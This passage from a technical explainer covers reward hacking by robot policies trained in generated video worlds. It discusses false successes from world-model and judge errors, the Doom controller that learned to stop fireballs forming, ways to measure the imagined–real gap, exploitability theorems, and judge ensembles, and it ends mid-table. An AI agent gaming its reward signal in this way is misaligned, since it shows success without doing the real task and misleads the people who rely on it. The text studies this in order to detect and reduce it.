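# Protecting Reward Judgments from World-Model Errors When Agents Train in Generated Worlds

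## How does an agent get rewarded for a success that never happened?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes the actions behind good scores more likely. This takes a great many attempts, which are easy to run for a program that plays a board game but hard for a robot arm. The arm is slow, someone has to put the objects back on the table after every try, and a bad movement can break the hardware. Engineers have long trained robots in classical simulators instead, where people write the physics by hand, but building a simulator that matches a particular workbench takes a lot of work.

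In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tried another way. They trained a neural network, called a world model, on video of a robot and the actions it took, until the network could predict what the camera would show after a given action. An agent can then act in a generated world, where the world model predicts the video that follows each action and no real robot moves. A second model, the judge, evaluates the resulting video and returns a verdict, often just "success" or "failure", which is used as the agent's reward.

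This setup involves no physical objects, so an attempt that looks successful might fail in the real world. The world model may show a cup in the gripper when the same movements would actually have left it on the table, or the judge may mistake a cup beside the plate for one on the plate. In both cases, the agent is rewarded for a failure, which is called a false success. Exploitation is training that increases the reward by making false successes more frequent.

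### The training loop

The agent in most of this work is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model being trained is also called the policy. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the training loop that later studies largely share.

1. The policy receives a few real frames of the table and an instruction, and outputs a short run of actions, an action chunk.
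2. The world model takes the latest frames and the chunk, and generates one new frame for each action. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, use eight frames at a time and run eight imagined environments in parallel.
3. The policy reads the generated frames as if they came from a camera and picks the next chunk. The two networks alternate until the attempt reaches its maximum length. The product is an imagined rollout, which can run to hundreds of frames.
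4. The judge scores the rollout.
5. A learning algorithm changes the policy so that the better-scored actions become more probable, and the loop starts again.

Judges vary more than the rest of the loop. Zhu and colleagues train a small video classifier on real footage, slide a short window along the rollout, and count a success if any one clip scores above a threshold. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the video and the task description to an off-the-shelf vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, samples five answers, and requires at least four votes for success. The judge in *World-Env* (2025) outputs a probability of success after every step, and the rollout ends as soon as that probability passes 0.5. These choices affect how easily an agent can earn a false reward. A single glitched moment is enough under the any-clip rule. Early stopping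 prevents the world model from generating later frames, in which the object might have slipped out again.

The learning algorithm is usually group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came to robotics from the training of language models. The policy attempts the same task from the same starting frames several times (eight, for Wang and colleagues), and GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group:

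advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the judge passes two rollouts out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passed rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one has −0.58. GRPO raises the probability of every action in the passed rollouts and lowers it for actions in the failed ones, with a limit on the size of each update. If the judge gives all eight rollouts the same verdict, there is nothing to compare, and both Zhu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues discard the group.

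GRPO spreads credit evenly over a rollout, so it reinforces the odd twist of the wrist that caused the world model to draw a grasp as much as the careful reach toward the cup. It also gives rarer successes more weight. When the judge passes only one rollout in eight, that rollout has an advantage of +2.65 and gets the largest push, even if its success is false.

To find out whether the policy has improved, researchers must run it outside the generated world. Most use LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks in a classical simulator. Its four usual test suites have ten tasks each. Spatial varies how the objects are arranged, Object varies the objects themselves, Goal varies what the robot must do with them, and Long combines several steps in each task. Wang and colleagues run 50 episodes per task. The simulator tracks every object's position, so it can report success without relying on images. In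 studies of this kind, the "real" success rate means the rate in LIBERO, and the imagined–real gap is the difference between the success rate in the generated world and the real rate.

### Wrong footage and wrong verdicts

A false success can come from an error in the generated footage or in the judge's verdict. In a footage error, the world model shows something that the actions would not have caused, and the judge reads the footage correctly. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a real gripper closes beside a piece of fruit and comes up empty. Given the same first image and the same actions, the world model shows the fruit in the gripper. Any competent judge, including a human, would judge that clip a success.

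A judging error occurs when the judge misreads faithful footage. Such errors are easiest to see when no world model is involved. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL on about 10,000 genuine LIBERO trajectories per suite, all with known outcomes. Its precision, the share of passed rollouts that had truly succeeded, was high on three suites but only 61.1% on Goal, where it also missed about three quarters of the true successes. On generated robot video, Khose, Zhang and colleagues found no single vision-language model that reliably predicts whether the task was completed.

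This distinction decides which defence can help. A second judge with different weaknesses may catch a judging error, but it is useless against fruit that is plainly in the gripper on the screen. Generating the clip again may expose a footage error, because the new version may show the gripper empty. If the footage was right the first time, it will probably be right again, and the judge will probably make the same mistake twice. Replaying the actions on a robot or in a classical simulator can expose both errors, provided that something better than the original judge reads the outcome. (Some cases sit in between. When a bowl half melts into a plate, the frame shows neither success nor failure, and the verdict depends on both models.)

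Wang and colleagues' results help separate the effect of poor video from the effect of a weak judge. Their first world model was trained without data from the four test suites. Its video was by far the worst on Object, where all the objects were new to it, and training in it raised real success there by only 0.8 percentage points. After they fine-tuned the world model on 500 rollouts from the suite, the gain on Object rose to 33.4 points. The same treatment on Goal raised the gain only from 8.0 to 11.2 points. Fine-tuning fixed the video problem that had limited the gain on Object, but it did little for Goal, where the judge was weak. Wang and colleagues also attribute the poor gains on Goal to the judge.

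### Why the footage goes wrong, and gets worse

World models are trained on too few failures. Zhu and colleagues point out that Open X-Embodiment, the large public collection of robot recordings on which they pretrain, consists mostly of successful attempts, and that a model trained only on expert demonstrations cannot simulate failure. In such footage, a cup nearly always rises after a gripper closes near it, so the network can predict well without learning that the cup's motion depends on contact. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that the problem is worst for near-success failures, attempts that go almost right, and a half-trained policy produces many of these. Zhu and colleagues therefore fine-tune their world model on rollouts of the policy itself, including failures.

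Errors then accumulate within a rollout. After the first few chunks, the world model's input is its own earlier output instead of real frames. If it draws a bowl slightly too far to the left, the next chunk starts from the misplaced bowl. Zhu and colleagues add noise to the input frames in training so that the model learns to tolerate imperfect ones, which slows the decline in quality. Duan and colleagues measured this decline by averaging three scores from 0 to 100, for the physical outcome, the positions of the arm and objects, and the appearance of the area around the contact. On one robot, the model Cosmos 3 scored 54.0 over the first 30 seconds and 26.6 over whole episodes of about two minutes. DreamDojo fell from 50.6 to 27.1. The best model, GE-Sim 2.0, fell less, from 73.9 to 63.3. The decline makes judging long tasks harder because the frames that show whether the task succeeded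 tend to come at the end, where the footage is worst.

Errors also accumulate over training. A world model learns from the behaviour of an early policy, and reinforcement learning then changes that behaviour. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies this drift and the model's reliance on its own generated frames as the two causes of compounding error. Reward pulls the policy toward whatever the judge passes, including situations where the world model is wrong in the policy's favour.

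### The monsters that never fired

The best-known demonstration comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which is much older than the video generators. The paper uses a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

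"World Models" recorded 10,000 rollouts of a player who moved at random. It trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. It then trained a tiny controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside these predictions. The reward was the number of time steps the player survived, and the count ended when the world model predicted death. There was no separate judge, so any false success had to come from the world model.

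In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that, in some rollouts, kept the monsters from ever shooting. When a fireball did begin to form, a certain movement made it vanish, which no movement does in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber gave two reasons. The controller took the predictive network's internal state as an input, much like a player with access to the game engine's memory. Also, a policy that looks good in a learned model usually fails in the real environment because it visits states far from the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

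Ha and Schmidhuber used randomness as a remedy. The network predicts a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how the program samples from it. At a low temperature, the program nearly always picks the most probable continuation, and raising the temperature makes unlikely ones appear more often. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each controller over 100 rollouts of the actual game.

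| Temperature | Score in the dreamed game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was almost perfect in the dream and slightly worse than random play in the actual game. At 0.10, the cause is simpler than exploitation. The network never produces the less probable continuation in which a fireball forms, so the monsters never shoot, whatever the player does, and the controller learns nothing about dodging.

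Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back and makes the agent's tricks less reliable. A movement that extinguishes a fireball by pushing the network into one particular state no longer works reliably when randomness keeps changing that state. The best real score, 1,092, came at a temperature of 1.15, where the generated game was harder than the real one. At 1.30, the generated game became too hard for the agent to learn much from it. The difference between 193 and 1,092 is not noise, but the scores vary enough that the exact optimum is uncertain.

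The dreamed scores also rank the temperature settings badly. The highest dreamed score came at 0.10, which performed worst of the five in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could tune the temperature only because they had the real game to test on. Adding noise also helps only against exploits that random variation can disrupt. If a world model produces the same wrong outcome in every random sample, the false success remains at a higher temperature.

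### The same fault in 2026

World models have since gone from generating blurry Doom corridors to generating video that can pass for a recording. WorldOracle, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether the generated outcomes are as realistic as the images. They recorded robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. The test set has 335 episodes, and in the human-operated ones about 40% of attempts fail. Each world model receives the first image and the recorded actions and generates the rest of the video, which Duan and colleagues compare with what really happened.

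All seven models tested placed the arm more accurately than the object it was handling. On the main robot, over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the object. An older model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. This makes sense, because the actions more or less specify where the arm goes, while the object's motion depends on contact, friction and grip, which the actions don't include. But the task's success depends on the object. In one drawer-pulling clip, the arm followed its real path closely, with a position score of 80.8, but the world model left open a drawer that the real robot had closed, and the clip scored zero for its physical outcome.

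The models were generally weak at predicting physical outcomes. GE-Sim 2.0 scored highest on the main robot, with 72.5 out of 100 over the first 30 seconds and 60.3 over whole episodes. The other four models tested on that robot scored between 51 and 56 over the first 30 seconds and between 33 and 42 over whole episodes. When the recorded actions came from a trained policy instead of a human operator, IRASim scored higher than GE-Sim 2.0 on outcomes (62.2 against 57.0, a difference within the margin of error), though it was far worse at tracking positions. Tracking a movement and predicting its result seem to be separate abilities.

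These scores fall equally whether a world model draws a success as a failure or a failure as a success, so they are not false-success rates. A vision-language model also scored the outcomes, although its preferences between clips agreed well with those of human raters. The scores may overstate how accurate the models would be during policy training, because Duan and colleagues replayed fixed recordings, with no policy searching for actions that the world model gets wrong.

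### How many of the rewards are false?

A small error rate can corrupt a large part of the reward when the policy is still bad at its task. Suppose that the policy truly succeeds in 10% of its rollouts, that the judge passes all of these, and that 5% of the failures appear as successes, whether through wrong footage or a wrong verdict. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 100 are true successes. Of the 900 failures, 45 get a reward anyway. That makes 145 rewarded rollouts, of which 45, or 31%, are false. In general, with a true success rate *p* and an error rate *f* among failures,

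false share of rewards = (1 − *p*)*f* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *f* fixed at 5%, the share is 83% for a policy that succeeds 1% of the time and about 5% for one that succeeds half the time. Low starting success rates are fairly common. For example, Wang and colleagues' policy began at 20.2% on LIBERO's Long suite.

In the 10% example, if the eight rollouts in a GRPO group are independent, all eight truly fail in 43% of groups. Such a group should be discarded, since it has no success to learn from. But in about a third of these groups, at least one failure gets a reward, so the group is kept with only false successes as its positive examples. These groups make up about one in five of those that reach the policy update.

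The effect of further training on the 31% share of false successes depends on whether the errors repeat. Suppose first that they are random, so any failing sequence of actions has a 5% chance of looking like a success each time it is tried. Failing sequences then earn an average reward of 0.05, while truly successful ones earn 1. Training therefore favours the truly successful sequences, and the false share shrinks as the policy improves.

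Now suppose the errors are systematic, so certain movements always fail in reality but always look like successes in the generated world. GRPO gives these false successes the same advantage as true successes in the same group. If training increases both in equal proportion until every rollout earns a reward, the imagined success rate rises from 14.5% to 100% and the real rate from 10% to 69%. False successes remain 31% of rewarded rollouts, but the gap between the two rates grows from 4.5 to 31 percentage points.

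Training can also make false rewards more common. A real grasp takes precision and sometimes slips. If a movement that triggers an artifact is rewarded every time, it earns more on average than the grasp, and training shifts toward it. If this raises the share of failures that are rewarded from 5% to 30% while real success stays at 10%, then 73% of the rewards are false.

Real training runs probably mix all of these. The published evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers report success rates far more often than the share of successes that are false. Jiang and colleagues saw imagined success keep rising while real success lagged, until they retrained the world model on rollouts from the newer policy. Training in generated worlds still usually helps. Wang and colleagues trained a policy in a world model that had never seen the test tasks, and its average real success rate rose from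 43.4% to 52.3% with a filter against false successes and to 49.4% without one. At the rates found in such experiments, false successes waste part of the training signal more often than they ruin it, at least over runs of 50 updates or fewer.

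## How is exploitation measured, and can it be ruled out?

The most direct way to detect exploitation is to count false successes. A researcher takes rewarded rollouts from early and late in training and replays their actions from the same starting positions on a robot or in a classical simulator. The fraction that fail is the share of rewards that are false. Multiplying this share by the imagined success rate gives the frequency of false successes among all rollouts, which can grow even when the share stays flat, because the imagined success rate can rise.

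Replays in LIBERO require only computation, yet few studies report them. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) came close to doing so in *Trusting Imagined Futures*. They executed short action sequences, of at most eight commands, in LIBERO and had a world model generate video of the same actions. A reward model scored each generated video from 0 to 1, and the researchers computed a second score from what had happened in the simulator. In 384 test situations, they compared an existing sequence with four alternatives. An alternative got the highest predicted score in 310 situations, and in 219 of those (71%) it turned out worse than the existing sequence. Choosing the sequence with the highest predicted score favours whichever one the reward model overrates most.

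Only 23 of the 310 (7%) met a stricter definition of overrating, with a predicted score of at least 0.58 and a real one of at most 0.42. Average quality rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, because the 91 improvements were larger in total than the 219 losses. Neither percentage is a false-success rate, because the scores measure a few movements rather than a finished task. But the tenfold difference between them shows how much the count depends on how researchers define overrating.

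Another measure is the judge's accuracy on real footage with known outcomes, including its precision (the share of passed attempts that truly succeeded) and recall (the share of true successes that it passes). *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a check on 48 real robot episodes, half of them successes. The judge passed all 24 successes and six of the 24 failures, so its recall was 100% and its precision was 80% (24 of 30). Precision would be lower for a policy that succeeds less often. If the policy succeeded 10% of the time and the judge still passed a quarter of the failures, 69% of the rewards would go to failures. A check on real footage also doesn't measure any of the world model's errors.

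The imagined–real gap covers both kinds of error and requires only two success rates, measured at several points in training. A widening gap is the classic sign of exploitation. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learning to assemble a nut earned more and more reward from a vision-language model without ever completing the task. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a gap of almost 100 points on a four-legged robot. In the learned simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. The learned simulators had been accurate on recordings not used in training, but their 10,000 rows of training data contained no falls.

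A small gap between imagined and real success rates is weaker evidence, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a policy really succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts, and the generated world shows 6 of those successes as failures and 6 of the 40 failures as successes. Both success rates are 60%, so the gap is zero, but 6 of the 60 rewarded attempts (10%) really failed. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy with GRPO for 200 steps inside its world model. Imagined success rose from 60.1% to 71.9% and real success, measured in LIBERO, rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, so the gap only changed from 1.6 to 1.3 percentage points. False successes could have become more frequent if false failures increased by about as much, but the simpler explanation is that little exploitation took place in this short run.

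Most studies report only the real success rate of the finished policy. This figure matters to anyone who wants to use the robot, but it also depends on the amount of training, the choice of data and the quality of the world model. Kong and colleagues' policy started at 69.0% on LIBERO. Further training on the existing action sequences, without any selection based on imagined outcomes, raised it to 73.25%, and the complete method reached 76.25%. Ordinary extra training therefore produced more than half of the total gain. Checking for overrated sequences added 1.47 points.

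### How large must a gain be?

Small differences in success rate can also come from luck in testing. If a policy succeeds with probability *p* in each of *n* independent test episodes, the standard error of its measured success rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Evaluations on a LIBERO suite usually run 500 test episodes. At a success rate of 75%, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. When two methods with similar success rates are each tested this way, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times as large, or 2.7 points. By the usual 95% criterion, the methods must differ by about 5.4 points before luck in testing becomes an unlikely explanation.

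| Test episodes per method | Standard error at 75% success | Difference needed at 75% | Difference needed at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one task) | 6.1 points | 17.0 points | 11.8 points |
| 500 (one suite) | 1.9 points | 5.4 points | 3.7 points |
| 2,000 (four suites) | 1.0 points | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |

A gain of three points on one suite could thus easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues tested a filter against false successes, which made a difference of 2.9 points averaged over four suites. With 2,000 episodes per method and success rates near 50%, a difference must be about 3.1 points to be distinguishable from chance, so the result falls just short. Testing both policies from the same starting positions can make a comparison more precise, because an easy start then helps both.

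Training results also vary by chance, and running more test episodes does not reduce that variation. In reinforcement learning, the random actions in the first rollouts affect which successes earn a reward, and so what the policy tries next. Measuring this variation requires repeating the training. Kong and colleagues trained three policies with each method. The standard deviation between runs was 0.4 to 0.7 points for the average over the four suites, and up to 1.4 points on a single suite. Their 1.47-point gain appeared in all three runs and is about three times its standard error. Their method's lead over a simpler filter based on logistic regression was only 0.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with three runs. These policies learned by imitating a fixed set of recordings. Reinforcement learning probably varies more from run to run, because each policy produces its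 own training data.

### Does success in a world model predict real success?

Several groups have tested generated worlds by running finished policies in both the world model and reality, then comparing each policy's two success rates. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines agreement as the correlation between the two rates across a set of policies. If each policy is plotted as a point, with one rate on each axis, a correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

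*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons with real robots. The team fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot data and compared it with more than 1,600 trials on a two-armed robot. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, success rates in the world model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but they were lower than the real rates. Human raters scored the generated videos, so the result supports using the videos but doesn't test whether an automatic judge would score them reliably. It also covers only eight-second episodes.

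The team also used mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure finds the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the world model ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all policies, so zero means a perfect ranking. Ranking a useless policy above a good one therefore raises the score much more than swapping two nearly equal policies. When the team tested one policy under four kinds of change to the scene, the violation was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86.

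Davies and colleagues got an even closer match in LIBERO. Their world model ranked eight policies, with real success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%, in the right order, with a correlation of 0.99. Over 300 starting positions, its success rates differed from the real ones by 2.8 percentage points on average, about as much as two independent batches of 300 episodes in LIBERO itself would differ. A public video model that they fine-tuned for comparison also had a high correlation, 0.91, but it underestimated the best policy's success rate by 18.3 points.

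Correlation ignores any constant error, and for reward purposes that error can matter more than the ranking. In *ProWorld* (2026), a world model trained without failure data had a correlation of 0.93 with reality, and the line through its results was

imagined success = 0.76 × real success + 18.4

On this line, a policy that never succeeds in reality still succeeds in 18% of its imagined rollouts, and all of those rewards are false. Adding failure data to training raised the correlation only to 0.95, but lowered the line's intercept from 18.4 to 10.5 points. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar bias in its baseline model, which tended to show the task being completed after a failed grasp. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks easier than they really were.

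The direction of the bias can change with the policy. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, tested the OpenVLA policy, whose rollouts were in the world model's training data. On the Spatial suite it succeeded 91% of the time in LIBERO and 69% in the world model, and its success rate was also lower in the world model on the other three suites. They then added random noise to its actions, which moved the policy away from the training data. At the lowest noise level, it succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the world model.

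Quevedo and colleagues point out that the world model still ranked the three noise levels correctly. But it scored the noisy policy above the original. Averaged over the four suites, the original scored 67% in LIBERO but 42% in the world model, where the noisy policy scored 50%. The standard error on that 50% is 15 points, so the reversal may be chance. If it is real, a developer who relied on the world model would have chosen a policy that almost never works. The final version of the study, *WorldGym*, reports a high correlation for real-robot policies, which a third-party summary, PaperNotes' *WorldGym*, gives as 0.78.

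None of these policies had been trained against the world model being tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator that works for familiar policies may misrank one that exploits an artifact. Agreement on success rates can also hide differences in how policies fail, and *WorldFailBench* (2026) found substantial differences of this kind in seven world models. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends testing a world model while a policy searches for the model's errors.

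### Why some exploitation always remains

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the reversal of two policies its definition of exploitation. Let *T* stand for the real dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after every state and action, and let *T*′ stand for the world model's version. Write *J* for the total reward that a policy earns on average, with later rewards discounted. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

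*J*(π) > *J*(π′) under *T*, and *J*(π′) > *J*(π) under *T*′

In other words, π′ is better than π in the world model but worse in reality. This is a property of the world model and the task, so it holds whether or not any training run finds the two policies.

The main theorem is that nearly every imperfect world model is exploitable. The exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as reality does, and cases where all policies earn the same reward, either in the model or in reality. The theorem applies only if the set of policies contains at least one whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any direction, without the policy leaving the set.

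The proof compares the gradient of *J* in reality with its gradient in the world model. The gradient at any policy is the direction of change that raises the reward fastest, and the two gradients usually differ a little. Suppose that in reality one unit of extra grip force adds 3 points to success and one unit of extra care in the approach adds 1, while in the world model force adds 1 and care adds 3. A policy that gives up one unit of force for one unit of care then gains 2 points in the world model and loses 2 in reality, so the old and new policies are the pair that the definition requires. Such a trade exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions.

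A world model could be safe from exploitation only if its gradient pointed the same way as the real one throughout the region. The paper shows that this would make the two rankings identical. With finitely many states and actions, *J* is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and the values of such a function in a small region determine it everywhere. Gradients that point the same way throughout the region therefore do so for all policies, and any policy change that raises the reward in the world model also raises it in reality.

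The same example shows why training in a flawed world can still work. An algorithm that follows the world model's gradient adds three units of care for every unit of force, which gains 10 points in the world model and 6 in reality. Real success falls only when the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, and the theorem does not determine whether or when training reaches that point. Davies and colleagues' run, in which both success rates rose together, is therefore compatible with the theorem.

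Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, had proved a similar result for rewards. They kept the environment fixed and compared a true reward with a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for it. They called the proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all policies that choose actions according to probabilities, a proxy is hackable if it ranks any policies differently from the true reward, unless one of the two rewards is constant.

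Skalse and colleagues' proof uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in the reward, so doubling every reward doubles the value. The proof does not carry over to world models because values are not linear in the dynamics, where one changed transition alters which states come next. The gradient argument covers both rewards and dynamics, and gives their theorem as a special case. Skalse and colleagues also showed that, for a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy reward always exists, apart from a degenerate case that the newer paper identifies, but there is no such general guarantee for world models.

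The theorem also applies to near-optimal policies, those within some small margin of the best possible reward, so reversals aren't limited to bad policies that no training run would produce. A slight change to the best policy changes its reward only slightly, so there are always enough near-optimal policies around it for the gradient argument to work. If the policies are near-optimal in reality, choosing the wrong one loses no more reward than the margin. But a training run finds policies that are near-optimal in the world model, and the margin doesn't limit how much real reward those can lose.

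### The safe horizon

Since small reversals are unavoidable, the paper asks when large ones can be ruled out. It calls a world model ε-exploitable if two policies exist for which reality favours one by more than ε and the world model favours the other by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, this cannot happen as long as the policy's effective horizon is no longer than

*H*(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] ÷ 2

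- **ε** is the largest reversal that the designer is willing to accept, in units of total reward. A value of 1 equals the most a policy can earn in one step.
- **δ** is the world model's worst error on a single step. For one state and one action, the error is the largest difference between the real and the predicted probability of any event at the next step. δ is the maximum of this over all states and actions, from 0 for a perfect model to 1 for one that is completely wrong somewhere.
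- **The effective horizon** is 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps, and 0.99 gives 100.
- ***H*** is the safe horizon, the longest effective horizon for which the guarantee holds.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, and *H* = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. For δ = 0.0001, the square root is 200 and *H* is 101 steps. Making the world model a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. The paper also offers a simpler, more cautious rule, √(ε/δ), which gives 10 and 100 steps for these two values of δ.

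The formula follows from a limit on how far the world model can misjudge any one policy. For an effective horizon *h*, the misjudgement is at most

*B* = *h* − *h* ÷ (1 + (*h* − 1)δ)

For a reversal larger than ε in both directions, the world model's estimate for at least one of the two policies must be off by more than ε. This is impossible if *B* is at most ε, so solving *B* = ε for *h* gives the safe horizon.

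A simple case shows that the limit is also tight. A robot earns 1 point per step while it holds a cup, and earns nothing more once it drops the cup. In reality, a firm grip never slips and a loose grip has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, but the world model swaps these probabilities. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, the firm grip is actually worth 11 points and the loose grip 11/1.1 = 10. The loose grip appears better in the world model, so a robot that relies on the model chooses it and loses exactly 1 point. With any longer horizon, the loss is greater than 1 point.

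### How far the theory reaches

These results do not directly cover the systems that train robots today. The results assume finitely many states and actions, and a policy that sees the full state. A robot's movements are continuous, and its cameras show only part of the scene. The paper leaves both extensions to future work. The condition on the set of policies is another obstacle, because a neural network has far fewer weights than there are possible images, so it cannot adjust its behaviour for each image separately. The first half of the argument still applies to the network's weights. If the real and imagined gradients differ in direction at some setting of the weights, some small change to the weights improves the policy in one world and makes it worse in the other.

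A more practical problem with the safe horizon is that nobody can measure δ for a video model. δ is a maximum over all states and actions, while a test set gives an average over the ones it contains. The four-legged robot's simulators did well on held-out recordings, but reinforcement learning still found states where they failed. The true δ of a video model is probably close to 1, because in some situations the model shows an object in the gripper when it is certainly on the table. At δ = 1, the safe horizon is 1 + ε, barely more than a single step when ε is small. The formula therefore offers no guarantee for rollouts of hundreds of frames, though it does support shortening imagined rollouts by starting them from recorded frames.

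The formula is also pessimistic for most robot tasks, because it allows for a reward at every step, while these tasks give one reward, for success. If the chance of a wrong transition is at most δ per step, then over *n* steps the real and imagined outcomes can differ in at most about *n*δ of the attempts. With δ = 0.0001 and 300 steps, that is 3%. With δ = 0.01 and the same number of steps, *n*δ is greater than 1, so the limit is no longer useful.

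Finally, the theory of the safe horizon assumes a correct reward, but in a generated world the reward comes from a judge that also makes errors. Even a perfect world model would leave Skalse and colleagues' problem in place. A designer might improve the reward by taking the lowest score from several judges, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, or discarding suspicious clips, but the result is still a proxy. Unless it ranks all policies exactly as real success does, it will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. Some of these reversals come from the defence itself. For instance, a penalty for unfamiliar situations can rank a good but unusual solution below a mediocre one that looks like the training data. Defences can make reversals smaller or harder to find during training, but they cannot remove them all.

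Guarantees are possible under weaker definitions of exploitation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a result as reward hacking only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, its repaired rewards prevent reward hacking in this sense. This is a useful minimum safety standard, but it misses exploitation that only limits improvement. For example, a policy that improves from 60% to 65% meets the standard even if it would have reached 80% without the false rewards.

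*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) aims to reduce the errors that a policy can exploit, rather than the average error. It treats training a simulator as a game against a policy that looks for the simulator's mistakes. Finding the most damaging policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's one-step error, as measured by a critic, a network that estimates future reward. That policy then shows where to collect more real data. In continuous control tasks, the method cut prediction error in the regions that matter for the policy by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best real performance.

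## Do several reward models catch what one misses?

If a judge mistakes a cup beside the plate for a cup on the plate, it will probably do so again when the policy repeats the movement, and training will reinforce that movement. A different judge might score the same video correctly. An ensemble scores each rollout with several judges and combines the results, so a policy has to fool more than one of them to earn a full reward. Most of the evidence on ensembles comes from language models, where reward models predict which of two responses people would prefer.

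### Building an ensemble

An ensemble is useful only if its members make different mistakes. The simplest way to get different reward models is to train the same model several times with different random seeds. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) did this with five reward models that started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same data. The seed affected only the order of the data and the initial weights of the last layer, which turns the network's features into a score. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) instead trained each reward model on a different split of the data. Coste and colleagues avoided this because a reward model trained on less data performs worse.

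Judges built on one pretrained model also share its blind spots. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each model five times, so that they could compare ensembles that share a base model with ensembles that don't. Few groups can afford that much pretraining. For robot video, a practical substitute would be vision-language models from different companies, although these may have learned from much of the same internet data.

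An option that takes less compute is to train several adapters, small sets of extra weights, on one frozen base model. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five, using 1.25% as many trainable parameters as their largest base model had. Adapters tend to end up alike, so the training objective included a bonus for diversity. The bonus is based on an estimate of how many independent directions the adapters' stacked weight matrices contain, which is low if the adapters are near copies. Putting several scoring layers on one shared network takes even less compute, but adapters protect better against reward hacking, according to an overview in *UMM-RM* (2025).

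### Combining the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the scores *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ of *k* judges:

mean reward = (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ) ÷ *k*

worst-case reward = min(*r*₁, …, *r*ₖ)

penalised reward = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized. Suppose three judges score rollout A at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and all three score rollout B at 0.6. The variance is 0.08 for A and zero for B.

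| Rule | Rollout A | Rollout B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 | B |
| Mean − 1.25 × variance | 0.60 | 0.60 | tie |

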